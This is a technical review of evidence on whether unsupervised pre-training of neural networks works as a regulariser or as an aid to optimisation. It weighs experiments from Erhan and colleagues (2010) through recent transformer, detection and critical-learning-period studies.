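Erhan and colleagues expected denoising autoencoders to help most in wide layers, but the effect was more general. Pre-training lowered test error in large networks at every depth but raised it in networks with small layers. RBMs showed the same pattern as denoising autoencoders, and results on Shapeset were similar. Erhan and colleagues consider this pattern incompatible with a pure optimisation effect.

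The narrow networks did worse with pre-training, which refutes the view that pre-training always makes descent easier. But we can't tell why they did worse from test error alone. A network with 25 units per layer has little room to overfit 60,000 digits, so its training error probably rose too. Training error would rise if the pre-trained start restricted a small network too much, or if descent got stuck from that start.

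In the 2010 experiment, pre-training harmed networks in which every layer was narrow, but it helped in the 20-unit test of Bengio and colleagues, where only the top hidden layer was narrow. The layers below it could still hold many features, which may explain the different results.

Erhan and colleagues attribute the harm to narrow layers having too little room for relevant features, and add that the features these layers learn may predict the label less well than random ones. They propose checking this by measuring how much information each hidden unit carries about the class, but left the check for future work. If they are right, the most informative unit should carry less information with pre-training than without it in narrow layers, and more in wide layers.

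### The 20-unit test without early stopping

In the original 20-unit test, pre-trained networks reached a training error of 0%, while randomly initialised networks got stuck at 0.59%. Erhan and colleagues objected that early stopping can greatly affect training error, so they repeated the test without it. This time the pre-trained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error.

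The two results may be compatible. In the original test, the randomly initialised networks had apparently stopped improving on the validation set while they still misclassified 0.59% of the training images. Training ended there, although further gradient descent could have fitted those images. If so, the original gap in training error was a sign of poor generalisation, because fitting more of the training set stopped improving validation performance sooner than it did with pre-training.

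The two studies also measured training error differently. Bengio and colleagues counted misclassified training images, a measure that cannot fall below 0%, while Erhan and colleagues plotted the loss. If the pre-trained networks in the rerun also classified every training image correctly, the randomly initialised ones can have reached a lower loss only by being more confident in the correct labels. The rerun is therefore good evidence that random starts were not stuck, at least with three hidden layers, but weaker evidence that pre-training prevents a network from fitting the data.

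### Ordinary penalties on the weights

Even if pre-training is a regulariser, standard L1 and L2 penalties did not match its benefit on MNIST. When Erhan and colleagues added them to networks without pre-training, a small penalty could help a little, but much less than pre-training did.

They take this to mean that regularisers differ in quality, and that one based on the structure of the inputs is particularly effective. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't support the regulariser view over its rival, because weight penalties would also fail to match pre-training if it worked by making descent easier. The result does rule out the idea that pre-training helps only by generally restraining the size of the weights, which was already unlikely because pre-training makes them larger.

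### Pre-training only some of the layers

In another experiment, Erhan and colleagues took networks with three hidden layers, pre-trained none, the bottom one, the bottom two or all three layers, and gave the remaining layers random weights. With RBMs on MNIST, pre-training more layers improved generalisation but left training error higher after the same number of passes.

This graded result is harder to dismiss than a single comparison between two kinds of network. If pre-training mainly helped descent, pre-training more layers should have lowered the training error. However, the networks were trained for a fixed number of passes, so those with more pre-trained layers might eventually have caught up.

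Erhan and colleagues also hoped to learn which layers are hardest to train. They expected most of the gain to come from pre-training the bottom one or two layers, which are furthest from the labels. Pre-training the bottom two brought a large gain on a much larger stream of digits, but pre-training only the bottom one did not. They call the evidence ambiguous.

### Where pre-training did help the fit

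Not all the results fit the regulariser view. With a single hidden layer, the pre-trained networks reached a lower training loss than the randomly initialised ones. One figure caption in the 2010 paper reverses this, probably by mistake, since the main text reports the lower loss twice and offers an explanation for it. Erhan and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not account for this result, and they propose an additional hypothesis.

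They suggest that pre-training may lose information about the label from one layer to the next. An RBM's hidden units don't need to represent an input that varies independently of all the others. If a pixel is lit in 30% of images whatever the rest of the image looks like, the pixel's own bias can account for that. Some of what a layer has extracted about the label may vary independently in this way, in which case the next layer would drop it. Fine-tuning would then have to recover that information, which may be harder in a deeper network. A network with one hidden layer loses little or none of it.

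This would explain why the advantage in training loss disappears with depth, but it would weaken the basin account. Deep pre-trained networks would then fit the training set worse because pre-training had discarded something useful that gradient descent had trouble recovering. Their higher training loss would be a side effect, not a sign of helpful restriction. The explanation also does not show why pre-training lowers the training loss of a one-layer network.

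A second difficulty is that five-layer networks failed to train without pre-training. If a network converges after pre-training but not from random weights, pre-training has clearly helped with optimisation. The networks probably failed because their sigmoid layers got stuck near zero, as Glorot and Bengio describe. The comparisons of training loss also stop at three hidden layers. Test error fell more at four layers, but the study does not report whether those networks fitted the training set better or worse after pre-training.

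Erhan and colleagues accept that pre-training can help optimisation in other settings. They call the lower training error of Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoders a strong sign of this, and suspect that the bottleneck is the reason. They also found lower training error after pre-training when the supply of digits was practically unlimited. They argue that the mechanism matters more than whether the effect is called regularisation or optimisation. If early training selects a basin and descent never leaves it, the result can look like regularisation on a small data set and like better optimisation on a very large one.

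### Convolutional networks with rectified units

All of these experiments used sigmoid units, plain stochastic gradient descent and images of at most 784 pixels. Erhan and colleagues warn that other data might give different conclusions. In 2013, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* noted in its appendix that it was still unclear whether pre-training would add any benefit when used with convolutional networks, large labelled data sets or dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training.

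Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) tried some of these combinations in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*. They pre-trained convolutional networks with rectified linear units as autoencoders on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned them on labelled subsets.

In Paine and colleagues' experiments with 100 labelled images per class, pre-training raised test accuracy by 4.09 points. Shifting and mirroring the training images raised it by 2.67 points, and dropout by 0.59. All three together raised it by 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so pre-training was not just a substitute for the other two. Paine and colleagues call pre-training's effect regularisation, but they report only test accuracy, and the pre-trained networks had seen 50 times as many images as the others.

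When every image has a label, pre-training brings no extra data, so the design is close to that of the MNIST experiments. Pre-training lowered accuracy by 0.67 points in this case, but raised it by 0.91 points in a separate comparison that added slightly shifted copies of the images. Neither comparison showed the large, reliable gain seen in the sigmoid networks.

### Recurrent networks with an unsupervised loss

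Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two effects directly in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to classify images that it read pixel by pixel. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Their unsupervised loss trains the network either to reconstruct a random stretch of the sequence that it has already read or to predict the stretch that follows. In most experiments, they trained the network on this loss alone for 100 passes through the data, and then on the sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

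Their criterion resembles the one in the 2010 study. If training accuracy rises a lot and test accuracy rises less, they count the gain as optimisation. If the network generalises better but is at most slightly easier to train, they count it as regularisation.

By this standard they found both, at different times. Early in supervised training, the pre-trained networks had much higher training accuracy than an ordinary LSTM, but test accuracy was 10% for all of them. As training went on, the gap in training accuracy shrank and the gap in test accuracy grew. The two unsupervised losses gave almost identical training curves, but reconstruction gave better test accuracy than prediction, so reconstruction must have done more than help the network fit the training data.

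This pattern doesn't confirm the basin account, because the unsupervised loss stays on during training with labels. It can therefore regularise the network at every step, much as weight decay does, whereas in the 2010 experiments pre-training acted only through the starting point. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the unsupervised loss in the second phase lowered accuracy by more than 3.6 points, a larger drop than leaving out the pre-training phase caused. Trinh and colleagues attribute the early optimisation gain to pre-training and the later regularisation to the combined loss.

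One of their experiments does isolate the effect of the starting point. The task was to sort short Wikipedia texts into 14 classes, with 560,000 labelled examples. The combined loss slightly worsened the results, so they used the unsupervised loss only for pre-training. Test error was 2.85% after pre-training with the prediction loss, compared with 13.64% for an LSTM trained without pre-training in earlier work. With so many labelled texts, an error of 13.64% looks more like a failure to train than overfitting, but they don't give training errors for this task.

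### Mixed signs from recent image models

In recent work, self-supervised pre-training sometimes lowers training error and sometimes lowers only test error. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) compares two networks trained on the same 4,000 labelled galaxy images, differing only in the encoder's starting weights. With random starting weights, the training loss fluctuated erratically and validation accuracy levelled off near 40%. With pre-trained weights, the loss fell smoothly. This suggests that pre-training helped optimisation, but the difference could also come from the learning rate, because a rate that suits pre-trained weights can be too high for random ones. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning each kind of network separately.

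*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports an effect closer to regularisation. When some training labels are wrong, a network can lower its training error by memorising them, but this raises its test error. Self-supervised pre-training on the task's own images reduced this memorisation, and it improved accuracy with both noisy and clean labels.

In *Escaping the big data paradigm in self-supervised representation learning*, Vélez-García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) compared the training losses of pre-trained and fully supervised models on flower photographs, using 2,040 labelled training images. The final losses were similar, but test accuracy was 97.1% with pre-training and 79.1% without. They infer that difficult optimisation does not explain the gap. The comparison is weak evidence about basins, though, because they froze the pre-trained network and fitted only a small classifier on top. They also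 report pre-training on 8,189 images, exactly the number of training and test images combined, so the network had apparently seen the test images without their labels.

### Transformers pre-trained on their own task

In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), Coser, Zollo and colleagues used the closest modern counterpart to the MNIST design. They pre-trained small transformers to fill in masked parts of the same data that they later used with labels, so pre-training added no extra examples. After 200 pre-training passes through the data, they fine-tuned the whole network for 100 passes and compared it with one trained only on the labelled task for 100 passes.

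The experiments used two image tasks, grey-scale CIFAR-10 and PathFinder, with each image presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. In PathFinder, the network has to trace connections in artificial images. Some runs pre-trained the network on one task and fine-tuned it on the other. The deeper networks in the table have three layers for CIFAR-10 and four for PathFinder.

| Task | Start | Training accuracy, 1 layer | Held-out accuracy, 1 layer | Training accuracy, 3–4 layers | Held-out accuracy, 3–4 layers |
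|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 69% | 48% | 88% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | 93% | 60% | 96% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on PathFinder | 84% | 56% | 97% | 57% |
| PathFinder | Random | 67% | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| PathFinder | Pre-trained on PathFinder | 77% | 70% | 97% | 85% |
| PathFinder | Pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | 85% | 68% | 91% | 68% |

Pre-training raised training accuracy in every case, even with a single layer and even with the wrong data. Coser and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation. By contrast, in the 2010 finding, networks with two or three hidden layers had higher training loss after pre-training.

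But the table also supports a regularising effect. The deeper CIFAR-10 networks fitted the training set about equally well after either kind of pre-training (96% and 97%), yet held-out accuracy was 72% after pre-training on CIFAR-10 and 57% after pre-training on PathFinder. This resembles the 2010 comparison at equal training loss and supports the same conclusion. Pre-training on either set of images made the training set easier to fit, but most of the improvement on new images required the task's own data. These are single runs, and the held-out figures are the best values reached during training, so small differences mean little, but the 15-point gap is probably real.

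Pre-training may raise training accuracy partly by helping the network learn faster during fine-tuning. On a small artificial task, it raised both training and test accuracy by about ten percentage points after 20 passes of fine-tuning on labelled data, but the advantage shrank when fine-tuning lasted 80 passes.

Coser and colleagues also found a specific reason why labels alone can train a transformer badly. In an attention layer, the output at position i is a weighted average of the inputs at all L positions, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼXⱼ. The classifier then averages these outputs over the whole sequence:

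(1/L) Σᵢ oᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) Xⱼ

The label loss therefore depends only on the total attention that each position receives, Σᵢ aᵢⱼ. At the start, all the weights are close to 1/L. If every position then attends slightly more to its neighbours and slightly less to distant positions, the totals don't change, except near the ends of the sequence, because each position gains as much attention from its neighbours as it loses from the rest. Ignoring those end effects, the label loss has zero slope in this direction, so gradient descent on it doesn't move the weights that way. The reconstruction loss compares the output with the input at each position separately, so it does have a slope in this direction whenever nearby inputs resemble each other.

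The proof covers a single, simplified attention layer, but the results of an experiment on full one-layer networks are consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, copying only the pre-trained weights that determine attention, and leaving the rest random, gave 60.7% accuracy. Copying all the weights gave 60.3%, and training from scratch gave 48.6%. The sigmoid networks of 2010 had no attention layers, so a different obstacle must have made them hard to train.

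## Does the advantage last when labelled data are plentiful?

An ordinary regulariser matters less as labelled data accumulate. Suppose we fit a single weight w to n noisy measurements by minimising the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty λw². The best w is n/(n + λ) times the average measurement. With λ = 100, the penalty halves the weight when n = 100, lowers it by about 1% when n = 10,000, and by 0.001% when n is 10 million.

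The basin account predicts that pre-training still helps when labelled data are plentiful, because further examples can't move the network to a different basin. In the conference version of their study, Erhan and colleagues compare pre-training to an infinite penalty on every solution outside one region of weight space, which no finite amount of data can outweigh.

### When every example is new

The cleanest test is to train the network on an endless stream of examples that never repeat. The gradient from each new example is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss over the whole population, so gradient descent directly reduces the generalisation error. The error on the next block of examples, measured before the network trains on them, is a test error, which Erhan and colleagues call the online error.

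Training error and test error also converge when the sample is very large, because the sample then closely resembles the population it comes from. Comparing test losses at equal training loss, which worked best on MNIST, is therefore no use here.

Erhan and colleagues approximated such a stream with InfiniteMNIST, which applies random elastic distortions to the original MNIST digits. They compared six networks, one for each combination of depth (one or three hidden layers) and starting point (RBMs, denoising autoencoders or random weights). Each network had 10 million updates, and the pre-trained ones spent the first 2.5 million on unlabelled images.

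The advantage of pre-training did not shrink as the networks saw more examples, even though the pre-trained networks had a quarter fewer labelled updates. Randomly initialised networks with three layers did worse than those with one, so plentiful labels had not made depth useful. The best strength for ordinary weight penalties on this stream was zero, as the textbook view predicts.

Erhan and colleagues then took two trained one-layer networks, one pre-trained as an RBM, and measured their errors on the 10 million images used in training. Both did best on the most recent images, because a constant learning rate gives recent examples more weight. On the earliest images they did about as well as on new ones. The pre-trained network had the lower error throughout, including on the most recent images, where one would expect a regulariser to weaken the fit.

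### Why both accounts can claim the result

Supporters of the optimisation account can point out that pre-training lowered the training criterion, which here is the generalisation error. A wide one-layer network can in principle represent the required function, so its higher error from a random starting point looks like a failure of gradient descent. Supporters of the basin account can reply that they predicted a lasting advantage, and that the starting point mattered even for one-layer networks, which should be easy to train.

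The conference version says that the results "seem to support an optimization effect explanation", and soon afterwards that the importance of the starting point favours regularisation. Its abstract calls for a more nuanced view of the two roles. The two explanations predict different answers to whether a better optimiser could close the gap from a random start, but the experiment used only plain stochastic gradient descent, so it could not test this.

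The conference version also contrasts InfiniteMNIST, where pre-training lowered training error, with MNIST, where it raised it. This contrast is weaker evidence of a reversal than the online errors of the three-layer networks, because the InfiniteMNIST measurement used one-layer networks, and pre-training had also lowered the training loss of one-layer networks on MNIST.

The experiment has other limits. Erhan and colleagues used only one random seed, compared with up to 400 per configuration on MNIST. The agreement between RBMs and denoising autoencoders makes a fluke less likely, but at each depth both were compared with the same randomly initialised network, which could have performed unusually badly by chance. The stream also contained little new handwriting. Its ten million images were generated from 60,000 originals, or about 167 versions of each, so the online error measures performance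 on new distortions of familiar digits.

The conditioning account also remains possible, because the randomly initialised networks used sigmoid units and the standard narrow range of initial weights. Erhan and colleagues did not test whether pre-training would still help better-scaled networks, such as those of Cireşan and colleagues, on an endless stream of data.

### Large labelled data sets without pre-training

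By 2012, the best-known result in image recognition came from a network trained without unsupervised pre-training. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of test images, and its top five predictions all missed the correct class for 18.9%. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of earlier methods.

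This showed that a large advance was possible without pre-training, but not that pre-training would have been useless. The labelled data were also less plentiful than they seem, since the network had about 46 weights for every training image. Other regularisers may have served the same purpose as pre-training. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* credits the success partly to artificially transformed images and dropout, and notes that dropout resembles the noise in a stack of denoising autoencoders.

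According to the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, layer-by-layer pre-training had brought "little or no improvement" when researchers had many labels, used suitable units and well-chosen starting weights, and continued supervised training for long enough. The three took this as support for the view that pre-training acts as a prior, which is less necessary when labelled data are plentiful. They had all worked on the 2010 study, which had argued that this prior was unusual because more data did not weaken it. A fading advantage is consistent with an ordinary prior but is evidence against the 2010 claim.

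Paine and colleagues measured the decline directly, by pre-training on all the CIFAR-10 training images and varying how many of them had labels. The table gives test accuracy from the comparison in which they added slightly shifted copies of the images.

| Unlabelled to labelled images | Labelled images per class | Random start | Pre-trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1 | 100 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
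| 10:1 | 500 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 5:1 | 1,000 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

Without the shifted copies, the gain of 4.09 points at 50:1 likewise became a slight loss at 1:1. With all the labels, dropout and stronger augmentation, accuracy was 86.44% after pre-training and 86.70% without it. These last differences are small, but they don't suggest a substantial lasting advantage.

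Paine and colleagues used STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images, and trained with 1,000 labelled images at a time, or 100 unlabelled images for each labelled one. Pre-training raised accuracy by 3.87 points, from 62.01% to 65.88%. When they also varied the colours of the training images, the gain from pre-training fell to 1.69 points, so this augmentation replaced part of what pre-training had contributed.

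Paine and colleagues explain their results by the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept the unlabelled set fixed, so the ratio fell only because the number of labelled images rose. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ratio or the number of labelled images matters.

### Training from scratch in computer vision

Researchers later asked the same question about ImageNet pre-training, in which a network first learns to classify labelled photographs. Their studies test whether a good starting point still matters when the final task has many labels, but not whether features learned from inputs alone are useful, because this pre-training is supervised.

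In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained networks to find objects in COCO, a set of everyday scenes with about 118,000 labelled training images. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a network finds the right objects and places boxes accurately around them. After 180,000 updates, pre-trained networks scored 40.3 and randomly initialised ones 36.8. After 540,000 updates, pre-trained networks scored 41.1 and randomly initialised ones 41.3.

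The longer training makes the comparison fairer, because ImageNet pre-training also takes a lot of computation. The number of pixels that pass through the network gives an estimate of that computation. Using the image sizes and numbers of passes that He and colleagues give, pre-training plus a typical fine-tuning run processes about 9.5 trillion pixels, and the long run from scratch processes about 9.1 trillion.

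They then reduced the number of labelled images. In each case they tuned the training settings for the pre-trained network and used the same settings for the randomly initialised one, which favours pre-training.

| COCO training images | Random start, AP | ImageNet pre-trained, AP |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

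With 1,000 images, the randomly initialised network reached the same training loss as the pre-trained one but generalised much worse. Erhan and colleagues had treated this pattern as the sign of a regulariser. Tuning the randomly initialised network separately raised its score only to 5.4. With 10,000 images or more, pre-training only sped up training.

The number of images a randomly initialised network needs to catch up with a pre-trained one depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, another detection task, about 15,000 training images were not enough, and the randomly initialised network scored 77.6 against the pre-trained network's 82.7. VOC images contain about 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with 7 in COCO, so He and colleagues suspect that the network learns less from each image.

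Networks trained from random weights also needed good conditioning. Most had normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size. An older design without these layers nearly matched its pre-trained counterpart, scoring 35.2 against 35.6, but it needed properly scaled starting weights and a very long training run.

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, found that ImageNet pre-training could even hurt performance. They used strong data augmentation and trained each COCO network until more training stopped helping. They also tested self-training, in which a network trained on COCO marks objects in the ImageNet photographs and a second network learns from both datasets.

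| Share of COCO labels | Random start, AP | ImageNet pre-trained, AP | Random start with self-training, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

Zoph and colleagues also tested pre-training without labels, using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to recognise two altered versions of an image as the same image. When they used all the COCO labels and a smaller network, the score was 41.1 without pre-training and 40.4 with SimCLR, the same drop as with supervised pre-training.

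The self-training results show that the ImageNet photographs were still useful when COCO labels were plentiful, but pre-training did not provide that benefit. Zoph and colleagues suspect that features suited to classifying an object can discard its position, which matters for detection. Training on classification and detection together avoids part of this problem, because the detection labels shape the features from the beginning. With 20% of the labels, joint training raised the score from 30.7 to 33.6, slightly more than pre-training did.

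The pre-trained networks still scored worse than the randomly initialised ones, which suggests that a starting point can have a lasting effect and that this effect can be harmful. If plentiful data erased the effect of the starting point, the two scores should have converged. However, the learning rate may have suited random weights better, so the result is only weak evidence that the starting point confines a network to a basin.

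### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

One explanation for a fading advantage is that pre-training acts like extra labelled data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by Hernandez and colleagues (2021) describes its effect on language models this way, and *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that pre-training effectively enlarges the fine-tuning set.

Suppose that the error rate is 10/√n for n labelled examples, and that pre-training has the same effect as adding 10,000 labelled examples. With 1,000 labels, pre-training lowers the error from 31.6% to 9.5%. With a million, it lowers the error from 1% to 0.995%. If pre-training instead leads the network to a better basin, part of the difference in error between networks with and without pre-training should remain however large n becomes.

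Some recent results fit the first pattern. *SS-DPPN* (2025), a study of heart and lung sounds, reports a relative gain of more than 10% with a quarter of the labels and smaller gains with more labels. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) found average gains of only 0.0074 with 5% of the labels and 0.0055 with 10%, on a score with a maximum of 1. With 20%, the pre-trained models did slightly worse (0.9145 against 0.9173). None of these differences was statistically significant.

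*Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) compared pre-trained and randomly initialised models on nested samples of the same molecular data. The researchers expected training from scratch to catch up as the samples grew, but where there was a gap, it stayed about the same. This looks more like a lasting advantage than a temporary one, although the result doesn't show what would happen with far more labels than were tested.

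The answer can vary even within one study. *SLICES* (2026) used intensive care records to compare a fine-tuned masked autoencoder with a transformer trained only on labels. Pre-training improved predictions of death in hospital at every label share tested, from 1% to 50%. For predicting death within 24 hours on one of the data sets, which method did better varied once the share exceeded 5%. The study did not equalise the amount of computation used by the two methods.

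Pre-training on the task's own inputs can help even when every example has a label. *Pre-train to Gain* found that on Clothing-1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with unreliable labels, self-supervised pre-training on the same photographs beat starting from random or ImageNet-trained weights. Unreliable labels carry less information than the same number of accurate ones, so supervision may still have been scarce. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the results of Coser and colleagues, whose transformers had clean labels that gave gradient descent almost no signal for learning local attention. More labels of the same kind would not supply that signal. However, their pre-trained networks had 200 extra passes through the data, so the comparison matches data but not compute.

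The amount of pre-training data can also matter more when labels are plentiful. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) pre-trained small networks on between 100,000 and 100 million simulated particle jets, then fine-tuned them to recognise one kind of jet. With the full labelled set, more pre-training data improved every version, and the average slope of the performance curve was 182.5, compared with 1.4 with 10,000 labels. Performance was measured as the inverse of the false-alarm rate, and this measure exaggerates gains for networks that are already accurate. For example, a 10% cut in false alarms raises a score of 100 by 11 and a score of 1,000 by 111. Supervised pre-training gained the most, so the benefit does not come only from learning from unlabelled inputs.

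*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) studies using a trained language model as the starting point for one twice as large, and counts the earlier training when comparing efficiency. According to its fitted curves, reuse is more efficient up to a certain number of training tokens (words or word fragments), and training from scratch is more efficient beyond it. Both stages use the same kind of prediction task, so this is not a test of unsupervised pre-training, but it again shows that an early advantage need not last. *EvoLM* (2025) also notes that too much earlier training can hurt later fine-tuning.

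### Which conditions decide the answer

The ratio of unlabelled to labelled data does not by itself determine whether pre-training helps. Pre-training helped on MNIST, where the ratio was 1:1, and on InfiniteMNIST, where it was 1:3 counted in updates. But Paine and colleagues found almost no benefit on the full CIFAR-10 set, where the ratio was also 1:1. How well the networks trained from random weights probably matters more. The digit networks had sigmoid units and poorly scaled initial weights, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional and had rectified units.

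Even if a network trains well from a random start, the labels must contain enough information for it to learn the features the task needs. That depends on the number of objects, the variety of the images and the reliability of the labels, as well as the number of examples. Training must also last long enough, because a short run can make slower learning look like a worse final solution.

When all these conditions hold, the advantage usually becomes small or disappears. Whether pre-training then still helps or does harm depends on how closely its objective matches the final task. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that training on the self-supervised and labelled losses together used data more efficiently than pre-training followed by fine-tuning, but was less reliable in specialised domains.

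## Do early examples fix where training ends?

According to the basin account, early training determines the region where a network ends up. The account combines three claims: early examples affect the trained network more than later ones do, gradient descent can't leave the region it has entered, and the network generalises better because it stays there. Each claim needs separate evidence, because early examples can have a lasting influence even on a network that is free to leave the region, and staying there can harm generalisation as easily as help it.

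### Redrawing one block of examples

Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST to test how much early examples influence the trained network. They divided a stream of 10 million digits into ten blocks of a million. They made ten versions of the stream, using different digits in the first block of each and keeping the other nine blocks the same, and trained a network on each version. They then measured how much the ten networks' outputs varied on a fixed set of test images. They repeated this for every other block, making about 100 training runs for each kind of network. The networks had one hidden layer, and the pre-trained ones again saw no labels in the first quarter of the stream.

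Redrawing an early block of training examples changed the final outputs more than redrawing a middle one. Pre-training lowered this variance, and even the first labelled examples after pre-training had less effect than the first examples had on a randomly initialised network. Redrawing the last block had the largest effect on both kinds of network, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the constant learning rate.

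The single-weight example of early stopping also shows why the last training examples have the most influence. If a training example shifts the weight, each later step multiplies that shift by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature. With η = 0.01 and h = 1, only 0.004% of the shift is left after 1,000 steps, so the first examples have almost no effect on the final weight. One would therefore expect the last block to have a strong effect whatever the loss surface, but the extra influence of the early blocks needs another explanation.

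Separate basins are one explanation. Another is that a network makes larger errors at the start, so early examples shift the weights further. These shifts could persist in directions where the loss is almost flat, even with nothing to confine the weights. If the curvature in such a direction is 0.00001, 37% of a shift survives 10 million steps. The variance of the outputs doesn't show whether networks ended in different basins or in different parts of the same one. It also doesn't show whether any of the ten networks was more accurate than the others.

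### Filters that hardly move

The same study also has visual evidence for confinement. Erhan and colleagues drew the incoming weights of first-layer units as images, known as filters, before and after fine-tuning on InfiniteMNIST. After 7.5 million supervised updates, the filters looked almost the same as after pre-training, and the weights had kept their signs. The third layer changed more. Filters from networks trained only with labels looked quite different from the pre-trained ones.

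Erhan and colleagues say that the weights "seem stuck in a certain region". The pictures do show that fine-tuning left the first layer close to where it started, but this could happen even if the weights were free to move. If stroke detectors already suit the task, the labelled loss has little slope in the directions that would change them. To test whether the weights are stuck, one would have to train the network on a task better suited to weights outside the region and see whether training reaches them.

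### Splitting one run into copies

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to measure when in training the minimum a network will reach becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They then measured the test error at 30 positions on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two trained copies, they counted the copies as having reached the same connected minimum.

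When networks were copied at their random start and the copies were trained, the error on the line between the copies' weights rose to the level of guessing for every network except a small one for MNIST. When the networks were copied a little later in training, this rise disappeared.

| Network | Images | Copies end without a barrier from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The random start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
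| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this on CIFAR-10, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained the copies for the full length whatever the value of k. The results were indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

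This is the best evidence that early training selects a region. After the first few per cent of training, the order of the remaining examples no longer affected which connected minimum the CIFAR-10 networks reached, even at the full learning rate. The result is weaker evidence that networks stay in the region selected early, because both copies could have left the region they were in at step k and ended up in the same new one. The copies also trained on the same kind of data throughout, so there was little to push either of them into a different region.

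Two details fit the 2010 account poorly. On MNIST, the order of the examples didn't affect which region training ended in, since even copies that split at the random start ended with no barrier between them. If the same was true of Erhan and colleagues' networks, the variance they measured came from movement within one region. This is only a possibility, because the LeNet was small and was trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The choice of region also made little difference to accuracy, which varied by only about 0.1 points across three random starts of the standard CIFAR-10 networks. Early training can evidently commit a network to one of many regions that are about equally good.

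### Early defects that do lasting harm

Erhan and colleagues noted that the outsized effect of early examples resembles critical periods in animals, windows early in life when a sensory defect does permanent damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested the comparison in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them to 8×8 pixels and enlarging them again. They switched each network to sharp images after a different number of epochs, then trained it for another 160 epochs, so every network saw the same number of sharp images.

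If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A second experiment varied when a 40-epoch blur began. The damage was greatest when the blur came at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast. A later blur did little or no harm.

The kind of defect mattered as much as its timing. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing every image with random noise did less harm than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the objects. A network trained on blurred images learns to ignore fine detail, which seems worse than learning nothing. The harm therefore depends on what the lower and middle layers learn from the early data, which agrees with the basin account's emphasis on features.

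Achille and colleagues discuss the 2010 study and doubt that the blur moves the network towards a bad attractor. They argue that the network would then either fall into the attractor or escape it completely, whereas the damage grew smoothly with how long the blur lasted. This is a good argument against a single bad basin, but it is less convincing against many basins of varying quality, which is what Erhan and colleagues had in mind. Achille and colleagues' own explanation still involves trapping. They suggest that the network passes through narrow, sharply curved parts of the landscape while it learns features, and then can't get back out of the wide valley beyond.

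Early training can have an outsized influence even without the growing nonlinearity proposed as its cause in 2010. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* finds critical periods in networks whose units are all linear. A defect in one of several input pathways did the most damage when it occurred early in training, and it did more damage in deeper networks.

### Leaving with larger steps

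Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a heavier distortion and a ResNet-18, and got the same drop in accuracy. The learning rate in this design starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% per epoch. If the distortion ends after 100 epochs, the network begins learning from clean images at a rate of about 0.005. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at that point, the accuracy gap almost closed. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy.

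Achille and colleagues had already found a critical period at a constant learning rate, and concluded that the falling rate couldn't be the cause. But their constant rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments was only 0.001, so the two results are compatible. Large steps mostly erase the effects of early training that small steps preserve, so whether the network is confined depends on the step size.

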